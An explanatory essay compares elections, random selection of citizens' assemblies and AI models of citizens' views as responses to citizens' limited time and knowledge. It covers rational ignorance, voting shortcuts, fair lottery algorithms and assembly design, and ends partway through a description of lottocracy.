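# Elections, random selection and AI models of citizens' views: three responses to limited citizen capacity

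## Why do citizens leave most public decisions to someone else?

In a democracy, citizens have final authority over how the state governs them, but they make very few public decisions themselves. Every few years they elect a legislature or a president. Between elections, legislators, ministers, civil servants and judges decide the tax rates, the rules for new medicines and the route of the next motorway, and most people never hear about most of these decisions. One reason citizens leave them to others is limited citizen capacity, meaning the time, attention and knowledge that an ordinary person can give to public decisions.

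Elections are the usual response to citizens' limited capacity, but there are others. A public authority can pick a small group of citizens by lottery and give them time to study a question. Political theorists call this sortition, and the ancient Greeks practised it. More recently, researchers have suggested building a computer model of each citizen that estimates what he or she would think with better information and time to reflect. To compare these methods, it helps to know whether citizens lack a reason to learn about public affairs or the time to do it, since a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

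### What an hour of study is worth

In *Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs treated political information as something that takes resources to acquire, mostly time. He applied the economic rule that an act is worth doing if its extra return is larger than its extra cost. The return on studying before an election is what a voter gains by backing the party that would serve him best instead of the other one. But he gets that gain only if his vote decides the result, so he has to multiply it by his chance of casting the deciding vote.

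Suppose the better party is worth 10,000 to him over its term, in whatever currency, and his chance of deciding the vote is one in ten million:

1/10,000,000 × 10,000 = 0.001

If an hour of the voter's time is worth 10, an expected return of 0.001 pays for about a third of a second of study. This assumes that studying is certain to turn a wrong vote into a right one. If the chance is only one in five, the return drops to 0.0002. Even if studying were certain to correct the vote, the difference between the parties would have to be worth 100 million to this one voter for a full hour to pay.

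A one in ten million chance of deciding an election is realistic, and rather high for a large country. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the odds a week before the 2008 US presidential election. For each state, they multiplied the chance that the winner would need that state by the chance that its vote would be tied in that case. A voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, while the average American had a one in 60 million chance.

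Downs concluded that it is irrational for most citizens to acquire political information in order to vote. One vote is so unlikely to matter that becoming informed takes more effort than it is worth, and staying uninformed for this reason is called rational ignorance. The argument covers only information that people would have to go out of their way to learn, not the "free" information, as Downs called it, that they pick up from the radio or from talk at work. It also doesn't imply that they should stay at home on election day, because casting a vote takes far less time than preparing to vote well. Somin (2006), in *Knowledge about Ignorance*, argues that it will often be rational to vote and irrational to become well informed first. Textbooks sometimes confuse staying uninformed with not voting, as OpenStax's *Voter participation and costs of elections* does.

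This is a public problem because nearly everyone would gain from an informed electorate. A government facing voters who knew which policies served them would have to follow those policies or lose. But each person would benefit from that government whether or not he had studied the policies himself, so each has a reason to leave the studying to others. National defence poses the same problem, which the state solves by making everyone pay taxes. Downs thought it hopeless to compel people to become politically informed. Nobody can measure well how informed a person is, people can't agree on what he ought to know, and the interference would probably harm people more than a better electorate would help them.

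Downs identified four groups for whom learning about politics is worth the effort: people who enjoy it, people who expect a very close race, people who want to sway other voters, and people who lobby the government. The last two groups are worrying because they pass on only the facts that help their side, and doing this on any scale takes money. Rational ignorance therefore gives extra influence to people who can afford to reach uninformed voters.

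Jeffrey Friedman, a political theorist, thinks this theory is plainly false as an account of how voters reason. In *Rational Ignorance Can't Explain Voter Behavior* (Cato Unbound, 2013), he notes that 70 percent of voters call their individual votes "really important". People who believe that can't be staying uninformed because their vote is unlikely to matter. In his view, they think they already know enough. The philosopher Adam Gibbons, in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, tries to combine the two accounts. Some people do have a rough sense that their vote won't matter, while others never consider the question but drift, without noticing, towards activities where their effort makes more difference. Gibbons's view seems right as far as it goes. Friedman's figures are good evidence that Downs misdescribes what voters think, but they don't change the calculation, since an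 hour of study returns 0.001 whether or not anyone works it out.

### Voting for other people's sake

A more damaging reply is that the calculation counts the wrong benefits. People vote out of duty or to take a stand, and many care how the result affects others. Including other people's gains changes the calculation a good deal. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). Assuming only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak, he shows that in any single-level election that isn't a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than one in the number of voters. As the electorate grows, this chance shrinks, but the number of people who benefit grows at the same rate, so the two effects roughly cancel.

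If the better party is worth just 100 to each of ten million voters, its victory is worth 1 billion in total, and a one-in-ten-million chance of securing it is worth 100. Study has a one-in-five chance of improving the vote, so its expected benefit is 20. A perfect altruist whose time is worth 10 an hour should therefore study for two hours. Someone who gives strangers a tenth of the weight he gives himself should study for about twelve minutes. These numbers are invented, but both times are far longer than a third of a second.

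The legal scholar Ilya Somin (2010) argues in *Deliberative Democracy and Political Ignorance* that altruism gives citizens little extra reason to study politics. Even a person who always put others first, he says, would see too little chance of her study benefiting anyone, and would give the time or money to a charity instead. His point about the odds ignores the size of the stakes, which Ord's argument includes. The charity point is stronger, because an hour that reliably helps someone may well do more good than an hour of reading manifestos. Concern for others therefore weakens the incentive problem without removing it, to a degree that depends on the person and on how close the race is.

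Even a citizen who is willing to do the work and wants no reward would need a great deal of time to follow what government does. Somin counts 15 cabinet-level departments in the US federal executive, 56 independent agencies and government corporations, and four "quasi-official" agencies. Spending two hours a year on each of these 75 bodies would take 150 hours, or nearly three hours a week, and would leave out all state and local authorities. Two hours is also not much time to understand a large body such as a defence ministry. Downs had already called the time needed to compare everything on which the parties differ "staggering". The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, in *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, notes that a person who understood a problem would still need an informed view on which of several complicated solutions to adopt.

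If anything, voters who care about others have more to work out, because they need to know how a policy would affect everyone, not just themselves.

Citizens need time to listen to each other as well as to learn about the issues. In *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1984) observed that electronic communication might overcome distance but that "the limits set by time are inexorable". He invited his audience to multiply the number of political messages by the minutes each one needs. If everyone in a town of 10,000 people speaks for five minutes on one question, the speeches take 833 hours, or about 104 eight-hour days.

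Giving people a stronger reason to learn, by paying them or making each vote count for more, may get them to study one question properly, but it can't get them to study every question. Gibbons, using a different argument, similarly concludes that whether incentives can cure political ignorance depends mostly on how complex the information is, and much less on whether the ignorance was rational. For the full range of government business, someone else has to do most of the studying, or something has to replace it.

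### What each method leaves the citizen to do

In an electoral system, citizens choose between candidates every few years, and conscientious ones also monitor the winner. They leave the study of issues to representatives, who, as Guerrero describes them, can give it most of their time and have staff to help. Voters can also use shortcuts such as party labels to choose a candidate with less work.

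Sortition gives a few citizens a great deal to do and most citizens nothing. The best-known form is the citizens' assembly, a group drawn by lot that learns about an issue, deliberates and makes recommendations or decisions. A less demanding form is the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive balanced information and discuss the issue. The time required of those selected ranges from a day or so to something like a career break. Guerrero has proposed replacing elected legislatures with many single-issue legislatures filled by lottery. According to Scott's *Ensuring Fair Value*, members would serve for three years, with a third replaced each year.

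A computer model would need data from the citizen but almost none of his or her time. A proxy model predicts what a particular person thinks now, for instance from survey answers. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines personal "digital twins" built on language models, which would act as assistants or go-betweens for citizens who can't take part in everything. A more ambitious model would estimate a person's idealised view, which is what he or she would think if better informed and given time to reflect. Inferring that view from data about the actual person is called extrapolation. The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's modelled democracy is a proposal of this kind, and would decide elections using statistical estimates of informed preferences.

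### Five criteria

All three methods save citizens time, but they put different things at risk to do so. Five criteria cover most of what people argue about.

| Criterion | Meaning | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | How closely those who decide, or the views that count, match the whole population | Whose views would be missing or too weak if we set the result beside a census? |
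| Accountability | The duty of decision-makers to justify what they did, and the power of others to sanction them for it | Who has to explain a bad decision, and who can make them pay for it? |
| Contestability | The practical ability of a person to challenge a decision and get it corrected | What can one affected person do about it, and who has to respond? |
| Cost | The money and the citizens' time that a decision takes | How much money and how many hours went into this decision? |
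| Resistance to capture | How hard it is for a narrow group to control a process that is supposed to serve everyone | Could the people who design the process get the result they want without anyone noticing? |

Accountability lets voters remove officials, and contestability lets citizens challenge particular decisions, for example in court. The two are easy to confuse because elected governments tend to provide both. Dahl lists the peaceful removal of officials and rights that citizens can enforce in court among the features of modern democracies. But a decision can remain in force after voters remove the minister who made it, and a judge can strike it down while the minister is still in office.

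Rational ignorance also weakens accountability. Guerrero calls accountability "meaningful" only when citizens monitor and judge their representatives on good information. A voter may not know what the representative did, may know too little about the issue, or may not know whether the result was good for anyone. Any of these gaps makes the power to vote someone out a weak threat. Guerrero expects this to lead to capture, in which officials use their office to advance the interests of the powerful at the expense of responsive or good policy. That definition fits elected officials. Assemblies and AI models have no seats to defend, but they could still be captured by whoever chooses the assembly's expert speakers or the model's training data, so the table defines capture more broadly.

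### How much experience there is with each

Of the three responses, elections have by far the longest record. Dahl traces their modern form, with mass suffrage, competing parties and free criticism of the government, to efforts since the eighteenth century to adapt democratic ideas to large nation states. By his count in 1984, about 40 of some 160 countries had the full set of institutions. Researchers can therefore draw on many cases to study how elections work and how they fail.

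There are several hundred modern cases of sortition, nearly all of them advisory or limited to one topic. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy democracies, keeps the main database. According to the OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation*, public authorities in 28 member countries ran 716 such processes between 1979 and 2023 with more than 80,000 randomly selected people, or about 112 per process. The OECD's *Innovative public participation* counts 733 in 34 countries, including non-members, and reports that permanent or regularly recurring ones rose from 22 to 41 between 2020 and 2023. Civic Tech Field Guide's *OECD Deliberative Democracy Database (2023)* says that each process must meet for at least one full day, use a stratified random sample (a lottery adjusted so that the group resembles the community) and be commissioned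 by a public authority, so the totals include small citizens' juries as well as large assemblies. Different criteria give very different counts. *2025 review* (2026), citing researchers at the University of Wuppertal and the campaign group Mehr Demokratie, gives over 400 for Germany alone. None of these cases is a national legislature chosen by lot, so claims about one rest mainly on argument.

Work on AI models of citizens so far consists of experiments and proposals. Political campaigns have started to take an interest. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed researchers about focus groups made up entirely of simulated voters, but these are market research and don't make decisions. Tests so far have compared the models with people's present opinions, and the results are poor. For *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Pew Research Center used a language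 model, Claude Opus 4.6, to build AI twins of survey respondents, then compared the twins' answers with those of real people on nearly 300 questions. The twins' estimates were off by 12 percentage points on average. They put approval of President Trump at 46 percent, compared with 34 percent among real people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that twins capture how individuals think only minimally better than "empty personas", though they do slightly better at sorting people relative to one another.

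Idealised views are even harder to test, because a pollster can't learn what people would think after a month of study by asking people who haven't done it. No public body is yet known to have decided a question by modelling such views.

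## How do elections let voters hand over the work?

Elections divide the work of government among parties, voters, representatives, and the opponents and journalists who watch them. Each group's role is easiest to see by following one proposal, such as a plan to pay for more hospital beds.

Before an election, each party settles its positions on hospitals, taxes, schools, defence and other issues, and offers them to voters as a set. Political scientists call this bundling. Party staff make the positions fit together, for instance by checking whether the party's taxes would pay for its hospitals. A voter then makes one choice between a few bundles instead of hundreds of choices between policies.

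After the election, the representatives divide the work again. In a draft chapter of a book defending representative democracy, Landa and Pevnick (2022) describe how legislators specialise through committees. Members of a health committee have a reason to learn how hospital funding works, and they hire staff who can talk to doctors and economists. They don't do the research themselves, but they learn enough to question those who do. Other members of their party, who share their broad values, often follow their lead, as senators did with Ted Kennedy on healthcare and John McCain on defence spending in the US. Many of the legislators who vote on the hospital plan therefore won't have studied it either.

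Once the plan is law, voters don't have to count the beds themselves. Opposing parties look for failures because exposing them helps at the next election, and journalists look because failures make news. Political scientists compare this to a fire alarm, which lets residents wait for the bell instead of patrolling the building at night. According to Landa and Pevnick, such alarms may seldom be needed. Where the press is free and government is open, ministers know that anyone who looked could discover their misconduct, so they behave better and voters have less reason to look. They call easy access to information "the watchdog that allows its owner to nap". On this view, an inattentive public can be a sign of good government. But a public that has given up on politics looks just as inattentive. Landa and Pevnick cite evidence that citizens pay more attention when they lose trust in officials,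 which fits their account, though they call the evidence only suggestive.

### What representatives may decide for themselves

Handing over the work saves voters time only if representatives can settle questions that voters haven't considered. In *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997), the political theorist Bernard Manin lists representatives' partial independence from voters' wishes as one of four features that representative governments have shared since the late eighteenth century. The other three are elections at regular intervals, citizens' freedom to voice opinions without government control, and public decisions that go through debate. Citizens can petition, march and write letters, but no law obliges a representative to vote as they ask. Some places limit this independence slightly, such as California, which lets voters recall a governor before the term ends.

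A representative can use this freedom as a delegate or as a trustee. A delegate votes as his constituents want, even when he thinks they are wrong, while a trustee votes for what he thinks is best for them. If constituents want more hospital beds, but the health committee hears good evidence that home nursing would save more lives for the same money, a delegate votes for the beds and a trustee votes for home nursing. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgement and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion.

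A pure delegate isn't much help to citizens with little time. He can follow his constituents' views on a bill only if they have some, so either they must study every bill or he must guess. A trustee studies the bills for them, but they may find it hard to tell whether he is serving them or himself. A representative may also vote for what his constituents already believe, even when he knows better, in order to keep his seat. Landa and Pevnick call this pandering.

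Landa and Pevnick's remedy is for representatives to explain their votes in public. Opponents and journalists can then check each explanation against the facts and against earlier statements, so a false one may harm the representative who gave it. A trustee with a good case for the nurses can make it and stay in office. But Landa and Pevnick concede that if he only has to explain himself to a small, vocal and extreme group, the practice may push him away from what most of his constituents need.

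In practice, voters seem to get a mixture of the two. Landa and Pevnick cite the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found that American voters often adopt the policies of politicians they already support. On issues that attract unusual public attention, however, politicians appear to follow the voters.

### Voting well on little information

Choosing a bundle still takes some knowledge, and most voters have little. They can make up for this lack with an information shortcut, a simple fact (such as a candidate's party or an endorsement) that stands in for detailed study. The best-known test of such shortcuts is *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* by the political scientist Arthur Lupia (1994).

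In November 1988, after steep rises in car insurance rates, Californians voted on five complicated and competing ballot measures to reform the system. The Los Angeles Times, in *California Voters Facing a Long List of Decisions Today*, put total campaign spending on them at $81 million or more. In a poll reported in the paper's *The State* (1988), 81 percent of respondents said television commercials had made the issues more confusing, and 15 percent said the commercials had made them more understandable.

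Lupia's exit poll tested what voters knew about the contents of the measures and whether they knew which measures the insurance industry supported. He then compared voters who knew many facts and the industry's position, voters who knew few facts but knew the industry's position, and voters who knew neither. *Unequal Policy Knowledge Amongst Voters and its Impact on Representativeness*, a student essay that MIT publishes as course material, reports that support for each measure differed by only 0 to 3 percentage points between the first two groups. Among voters who knew few facts, support differed by 7 to 47 points between those who knew the industry's position and those who didn't.

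The shortcut works even though few drivers would take an insurance company's advice. A driver who wants cheaper insurance can guess that the industry wants the opposite, look up which side it is on, and vote the other way. Gaps as large as 47 points can easily decide a close vote. Proposition 103, the measure backed by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, passed with only 51 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Public's Enthusiasm Over Prop. 103 Passage Has Risen, Poll Finds*.

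Lupia writes in *Are the State's Voters Up to the Task?*, in the Los Angeles Times, that party affiliation and endorsements are the most effective shortcuts in elections between candidates. He notes in slides on *The Democratic Dilemma* (2004), his book with Mathew McCubbins, that most legislators also use shortcuts to decide on most of the hundreds or thousands of bills their legislatures consider.

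### When shortcuts mislead

A shortcut's value depends on how well the voter judges its source. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, a voter has to choose between two options, and a speaker tells her which is better. She doesn't know whether he shares her interests or knows the answer. If nothing discourages lying, she should follow his advice only if he is more likely than not to share her interests and there is some chance that he knows the answer.

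Suppose a speaker certainly knows the answer. He tells the voter the truth if he shares her interests and lies if his are opposed, so her chance of choosing correctly by following him is the chance that he shares her interests. If she thinks that chance is 80 percent but it is really 30, she will follow him and be right 30 percent of the time, when tossing a coin would have made her right half the time. A penalty for lying, or a good chance that somebody checks the claim, can make advice useful even from a speaker she has no reason to trust.

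Voters' beliefs about the speaker matter a good deal in practice. In a survey experiment with 1,464 people, Lupia and McCubbins told some participants that a talk show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending on prisons. The researchers concluded that people were swayed more by whether they thought the host knew about the subject and usually agreed with them than by whether they shared his ideology. Voters can misjudge both a speaker's knowledge and how often he agrees with them, and a clever campaign can encourage these mistakes. Lupia's doctoral thesis, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), had already shown that rational voters who lack certain kinds of information can vote for the outcome they like least, which well-funded groups can exploit.

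Lupia calls a vote competent if the voter would have cast the same vote with more information. Even the 1988 result is only indirect evidence of this, because it shows that one group voted like a better-informed group, and the better-informed group might have been voting badly too. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, therefore asked voters what policy they wanted and checked whether they had voted for it. They interviewed 1,002 people leaving the polls in San Diego in 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have made California's utilities generate half their energy from renewable sources by 2025.

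As in Lupia's study, voters who knew that the utilities opposed the measure voted like those who knew its basic contents. But neither kind of knowledge made people more likely to vote for the policy they had said they wanted. Most voters did that anyway, including those who knew neither thing. People who favoured renewable energy voted against the measure far more often than opponents of renewable energy voted for it, perhaps because confused voters play safe by voting no. Burnett and colleagues admit that some of these supporters may instead have understood the measure and thought it a bad one. In their sample, 72 percent of those over 25 had degrees, compared with 35 percent in the city, so it isn't a good guide to how less educated voters cope.

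### One vote for five issues

A voter who knows everything about the parties still has only one vote to spend on a bundle. Suppose five issues matter to him equally:

| Issue | The voter | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hospital beds | For | For | Against |
| Higher income tax | For | For | Against |
| Free school meals | For | For | Against |
| New nuclear plants | For | Against | For |
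| Rent control | Against | For | Against |

A voter might agree with party A on three issues and with party B on two, nuclear plants and rent control. If he votes for party A, he helps elect a government that he opposes on those two issues. If nuclear power matters more to him than the other four issues together, he will vote for party B and help elect a government that he opposes on three. His ballot doesn't show which issues decided his vote. Five yes-or-no issues allow 32 combinations of views, but he can choose between only two parties.

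This means a party can win a majority of votes even when most voters oppose each of its policies. Say party A wins 60 percent of the vote, each of its voters disagrees with it on two of the five issues, and the disagreements are spread evenly. On any one issue, three fifths of party A's voters agree with it, which is 36 percent of the electorate. If party B's voters agree with their own party on everything, the other 64 percent opposes the winner on every issue. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox, after Moisei Ostrogorski, an early critic of party organisations. Real disagreements are rarely so neat, but the winning party's policies can still lack majority support. Separate referendums on the five issues would avoid the problem, but voters would have to study five questions.

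### Are elections only a makeshift?

Some founders of representative government valued elections as a way for citizens to leave governing to others. Manin points to Emmanuel Sieyès, a leading thinker of the French Revolution, who held that people in commercial societies are busy earning a living and do better to entrust government to people who can give it all their time. This differs from the common defence that elections are needed because citizens cannot all fit into one room to make the laws themselves.

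Landa and Pevnick go further and argue that elections have epistemic merits, meaning they tend to produce careful, well-informed decisions. Their argument doesn't require people to agree first on which policies are right. Similarly, before people know who will win an election, they can agree that a prediction market is a better guide to the result than an astrologer, because they understand why the market tends to work.

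Their main reason is that a representative is far more likely than an ordinary voter to cast the deciding vote. Downs's self-interested voter could expect to gain only 0.0002 by studying. With the same stakes, a legislator with a one-in-a-hundred chance of deciding a bill can expect to gain 20, enough to pay for two hours of his time. He has this incentive to study even if he was no cleverer than his neighbours before the election. But someone drawn by lot for the same seat would be just as likely to cast the deciding vote. Influence alone may also tempt people to serve themselves, so Landa and Pevnick rest their case against lotteries largely on the elected member's wish to keep his seat.

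Landa and Pevnick use Condorcet's jury theorem to argue against lawmaking by referendum. Under the theorem, if members of a group judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. With 101 legislators who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if a million voters are each right 49 percent of the time, the majority will almost certainly be wrong. Landa and Pevnick think legislators are more likely than voters to be right more than half the time, because they have a reason to study the issues. They think voters are also more likely to be right that often when they only have to judge results, since it is easier to see that the economy is doing badly than to know how to fix it.

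The second half of this argument seems stronger to me, in that it relies less on the theorem. Legislators who follow their party's health specialist aren't judging independently, so a chamber of 101 may contain only a handful of separate judgements.

Elections may also select better people. James Madison hoped in *Federalist* No. 10 that elected representatives would "refine and enlarge the public views", though he warned that schemers might win votes and then betray the voters. Landa and Pevnick cite evidence that some existing systems select for traits associated with good performance. They also grant that in large countries there is ample reason to worry that elections favour the "ambitious, hubristic, shameless and power-hungry", especially if they are rich and well connected. The balance between these effects depends on matters such as campaign finance, term limits and politicians' pay.

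Landa and Pevnick make all these claims about well-designed elections, and they say many existing democracies fall well short. A legislature full of ignorant members therefore wouldn't refute the claims. For the same reason, their case rests mostly on argument and gives only limited support to the elections countries hold now.

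## How does random selection concentrate attention in a few citizens?

A lottery gives a few citizens enough influence to make study worthwhile. Downs's voter could expect to gain only 0.0002 by studying before a national election. If he sat in an assembly of 101 people deciding a question by majority, with the same stakes, his vote would be decisive whenever the other 100 split evenly. When each of them is equally likely to vote either way, that happens about 8 percent of the time, and his expected gain from studying rises to 160, enough to cover 16 hours of study at 10 an hour. When each is 60 percent likely to vote for the same option, an even split happens only about 1 percent of the time, and the gain falls to 20, the same as for the legislator deciding a bill.

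These figures don't include the effect of discussion. In an assembly of 100 people, a member can change other votes by asking a good question or describing his mother's month in hospital. But most assemblies only advise, and if the government follows the advice half the time, the gain from voting is half as large.

Either way, self-interest alone doesn't justify the time that assemblies take. Members typically spend at least 40 hours on the work, according to FIDE's *Organising a Democratic Lottery*, and 40 hours would cost this voter 400. Organisers offset some of this cost. The OECD notes that they often pay members, refund their expenses and provide or pay for childcare. A fixed timetable also helps members concentrate, because once they have set aside a day for the assembly, they have little else to do but listen.

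Random selection gives only the citizens who are picked an added reason to study an issue such as hospital funding, and they don't need to start until after the draw.

### From a question to a report

Suppose a regional government wants an assembly's advice on its plan for more hospital beds. It first has to write the remit, the question the assembly must answer. newDemocracy's *UNDEF Handbook* (2018), a guide for the United Nations Democracy Fund, puts the remit first among the organisers' decisions, ahead of the time available, the number of members and the information they receive. Whoever writes the remit has some power over the answer. "Should the region pay for 500 more beds?" invites a yes or a no, while "How should the region spend an extra 50 million on care for older people?" leaves room for home nursing.

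A citizens' assembly takes months to prepare, so it can't give a government an answer within a week. Organisers typically need at least two months to secure a clear commitment from the authority and design the process, according to DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, and the lottery can take two more. The members then meet for at least four full days, often spread over several months.

Organisers first send thousands of invitations to people or addresses chosen by lottery. In the British assemblies described by the RSA, a charity, the letters went to households. If only one person per household may accept, someone who lives alone has a better chance of being picked than someone who lives with four other adults. Usually only 2 to 5 percent of people reply, so 5,000 letters bring in 100 to 250 volunteers. A second lottery among the volunteers picks the members.

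The members begin by learning. They might hear a health economist, a hospital manager, a district nurse and a patients' group, and question each of them. Then they split into small groups, where a facilitator tries to make sure that everyone speaks. Groups can drift towards agreement simply because disagreeing is uncomfortable, and Guerrero recommends assigning some people to argue the other side. The groups draft recommendations, the assembly combines and amends them, and the members vote. In DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, the members' work ends when they deliver the recommendations, and a follow-up stage comes next.

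### The lottery among volunteers

People who reply to the letter differ from people who don't. Graduates, for instance, tend to volunteer more often. Organisers correct for this with quotas, which set upper and lower limits on the number of members with a given characteristic. A 40-person panel might need between 19 and 21 women, with similar limits for age groups and levels of education.

Quotas make the volunteers' chances unequal. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers have degrees, compared with half the population, and the panel has 20 places. To match the population, ten places go to graduates and ten to non-graduates. Each of the 20 non-graduate volunteers then has a 50 percent chance of selection, while each of the 80 graduates has a 12.5 percent chance. No method of drawing names can avoid this without breaking the quota.

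Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* that a bad selection method can add inequality that the quotas don't require. In an example invented for this report, eight people volunteer for a panel of two, which must have one man and one woman, and one graduate and one non-graduate. The volunteers are three women with degrees, three men without degrees, one woman without a degree and one man with a degree.

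Ten pairs meet the quotas. Nine of them combine a woman with a degree and a man without, and the tenth consists of the two remaining volunteers. If the organisers pick one of the ten pairs at random, each of those two has a 10 percent chance of serving, and each of the other six has a 30 percent chance. If they instead give the tenth pair a 25 percent chance and divide the other 75 percent equally among the nine, each of the eight volunteers has a 25 percent chance, and the panel still meets every quota.

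Real pools have hundreds of volunteers and far too many possible panels to list. Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and works out the fairest odds for drawing one of them. It then searches for another panel that would make the odds fairer, adds it, and recalculates. When no further panel would help, it draws one panel at random using the final odds. The version now in use, LEXIMIN, first makes the lowest selection chance of any volunteer as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on.

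Older programs filled the panel one person at a time, choosing at random among volunteers who seemed unlikely to make a quota impossible to meet later. They usually found a panel that met the quotas, but they didn't control each volunteer's chance of being chosen. Flanigan and colleagues compared one such program, LEGACY, with LEXIMIN on data from ten real panels in Europe and North America. In nine of the ten, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance of serving. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, so an equal chance would have been 6.4 percent. The volunteer least likely to be chosen had at most a 0.03 percent chance under LEGACY, compared with 2.6 percent under LEXIMIN.

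That is still less than half of an equal share, because of the quotas. The people whom LEGACY nearly shut out had several characteristics that were common among volunteers. Such people are more likely to enter the second lottery, but not by enough to make up for LEGACY's odds. Flanigan and colleagues calculated that the unluckiest would typically have to volunteer about 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible when 2 to 5 percent of people already volunteer.

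LEXIMIN makes the chances of selection as equal as it can, but only among volunteers. A citizen who throws away the invitation letter has no chance of serving under any algorithm.

The method also makes the draw easier to check. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues converted the algorithm's odds into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and lottery machines drew three digits in public to choose one. Volunteers could work out their own chances, or anyone else's, by counting the panels that included that person.

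### How many people are enough?

Citizens who don't study an issue need a reason to rely on the few who do. Guerrero takes one from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who distinguishes representatives who follow their constituents' opinions from representatives whose views indicate what the others would think. A voter expects her elected member to agree with her because the member follows her opinion. With a randomly selected assembly, she can infer that if people like her came to favour home nursing after studying it, she probably would have too. This inference requires the assembly to resemble the public, which depends partly on its size.

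For a simple random sample, pollsters calculate the 95 percent margin of error as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of people sampled and p is the share of the public that holds a view. The margin is widest when p is one half, and for 100 people it is then 1.96 × 0.05, or about 10 percentage points. So if half the public wants more beds, about 95 samples in 100 will contain between 40 and 60 percent who want them. The size of the country hardly matters, so a sample of 100 people is about as accurate for Germany as for Luxembourg.

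A difference of 10 points can reverse the result of a close dispute. Suppose 55 percent of the public favours a policy and 100 people chosen at random vote as they would have voted at home. The table compares assemblies of different sizes, excluding ties, and shows how long each member could speak if they shared 40 hours equally.

| Members | 95 percent margin | Chance of a majority against the policy | Speaking time each |
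|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 points | 24% | 100 minutes |
| 100 | 10 points | 13% | 24 minutes |
| 450 | 5 points | 1.5% | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3 points | under 0.1% | 2.4 minutes |

The risk falls quickly when the public is less evenly divided. If 60 percent favour the policy, an assembly of 100 has a majority against it less than 2 percent of the time. Small minorities may be left out entirely, since a group that makes up 1 percent of the population would have no member in 37 percent of such assemblies.

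Halving an assembly's margin of error takes four times as many members, which leaves each with a quarter of the speaking time in full sessions. Splitting into groups of eight gives everyone more time to talk, but each member then hears directly from only seven others, whether the assembly has 100 members or 1,000. With 1,000 members, someone also has to combine the drafts of 125 groups instead of about a dozen. Members of a larger assembly also have less reason to prepare, because each vote is less likely to decide the outcome. In an evenly divided assembly of about 1,000, a member's chance of casting the deciding vote is 2.5 percent, compared with 8 percent in one of about 100.

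The table assumes a simple random sample, but no real assembly is one. Quotas remove chance variation in the characteristics they cover, but they can't correct for views that make people more or less likely to volunteer. The table also describes members' opinions when they arrive, and the purpose of an assembly is to let members reconsider those opinions, so some may change.

### Advice, a second chamber or the whole legislature

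Almost all existing assemblies give advice. The OECD recorded 148 new processes in its member countries between 2021 and 2023, with a peak of 62 in 2021. Of these, 103 were local or regional and 45 were national. Sixty of the 148 dealt with the environment. In Germany, *2025 review* lists 58 assemblies that started or finished in 2025, only one of them federal, down from a peak of 76 assemblies in 2022.

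The European Commission's panel on "democratic resilience" brought together about 150 people from all 27 member states, an average of fewer than six per country. They met for three sessions and gave the Commission 23 recommendations, on subjects from media literacy to artificial intelligence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The Commission promised only that the proposals would "inform" its work.

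Some advisory bodies are now permanent or meet regularly. Mehr Demokratie's *Permanent citizens' assemblies worldwide* lists 38 in 14 countries and territories, including several founded in 2026. The list is generous, and one entry, in the Japanese city of Shizuoka, held its last well-documented round some years ago. The OECD counts only 19 permanent cases, 13 of them local, perhaps because it leaves out assemblies that recur but aren't permanent. In East Belgium, a standing council drawn by lot chooses the topics, sets up a new assembly for each, and checks what politicians do with the recommendations. South Korea created a national climate assembly by law in 2026 and recruited its members by dialling random phone numbers. New Caledonia's assembly, which advises its Congress, has 24 members, so it belongs in the first row of the table.

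If a second chamber of the legislature were chosen by lot, an elected chamber would still write most laws, and the citizens' chamber could revise, delay or block them, depending on the constitution. Its members would have to study bills on any subject the elected chamber sent them, so they would lose much of the advantage of an assembly that studies a single topic. No national parliament has such a chamber, and the closest evidence comes from assemblies that lack its powers.

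Guerrero would go further and replace the elected legislature with a system he calls lottocracy. His earlier article proposed thirty chambers of 300 members, with each chamber responsible for one area such as agriculture, health or immigration. His 2024 book, *Lottocracy*, proposes twenty chambers of 450. Each year 3,000 new members would join, 150 to a chamber, for three years. Other bodies of citizens would carry out policy and keep the chambers consistent with each other.

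The article divides the year into two sessions. Members choose an agenda, hear experts and affected groups, consult the public, deliberate, draft a law, publish the draft for comment and vote. A chamber could pass laws alone, or jointly with the executive or another chamber. According to Boston Review, only the 300 members in their second or third year would choose the agenda, from proposals by citizens' and advocacy groups. Service would be voluntary. The article suggests pay of about $500,000 a year. The book suggests at least $100,000, or 1.1 times their usual income for people who earn more.

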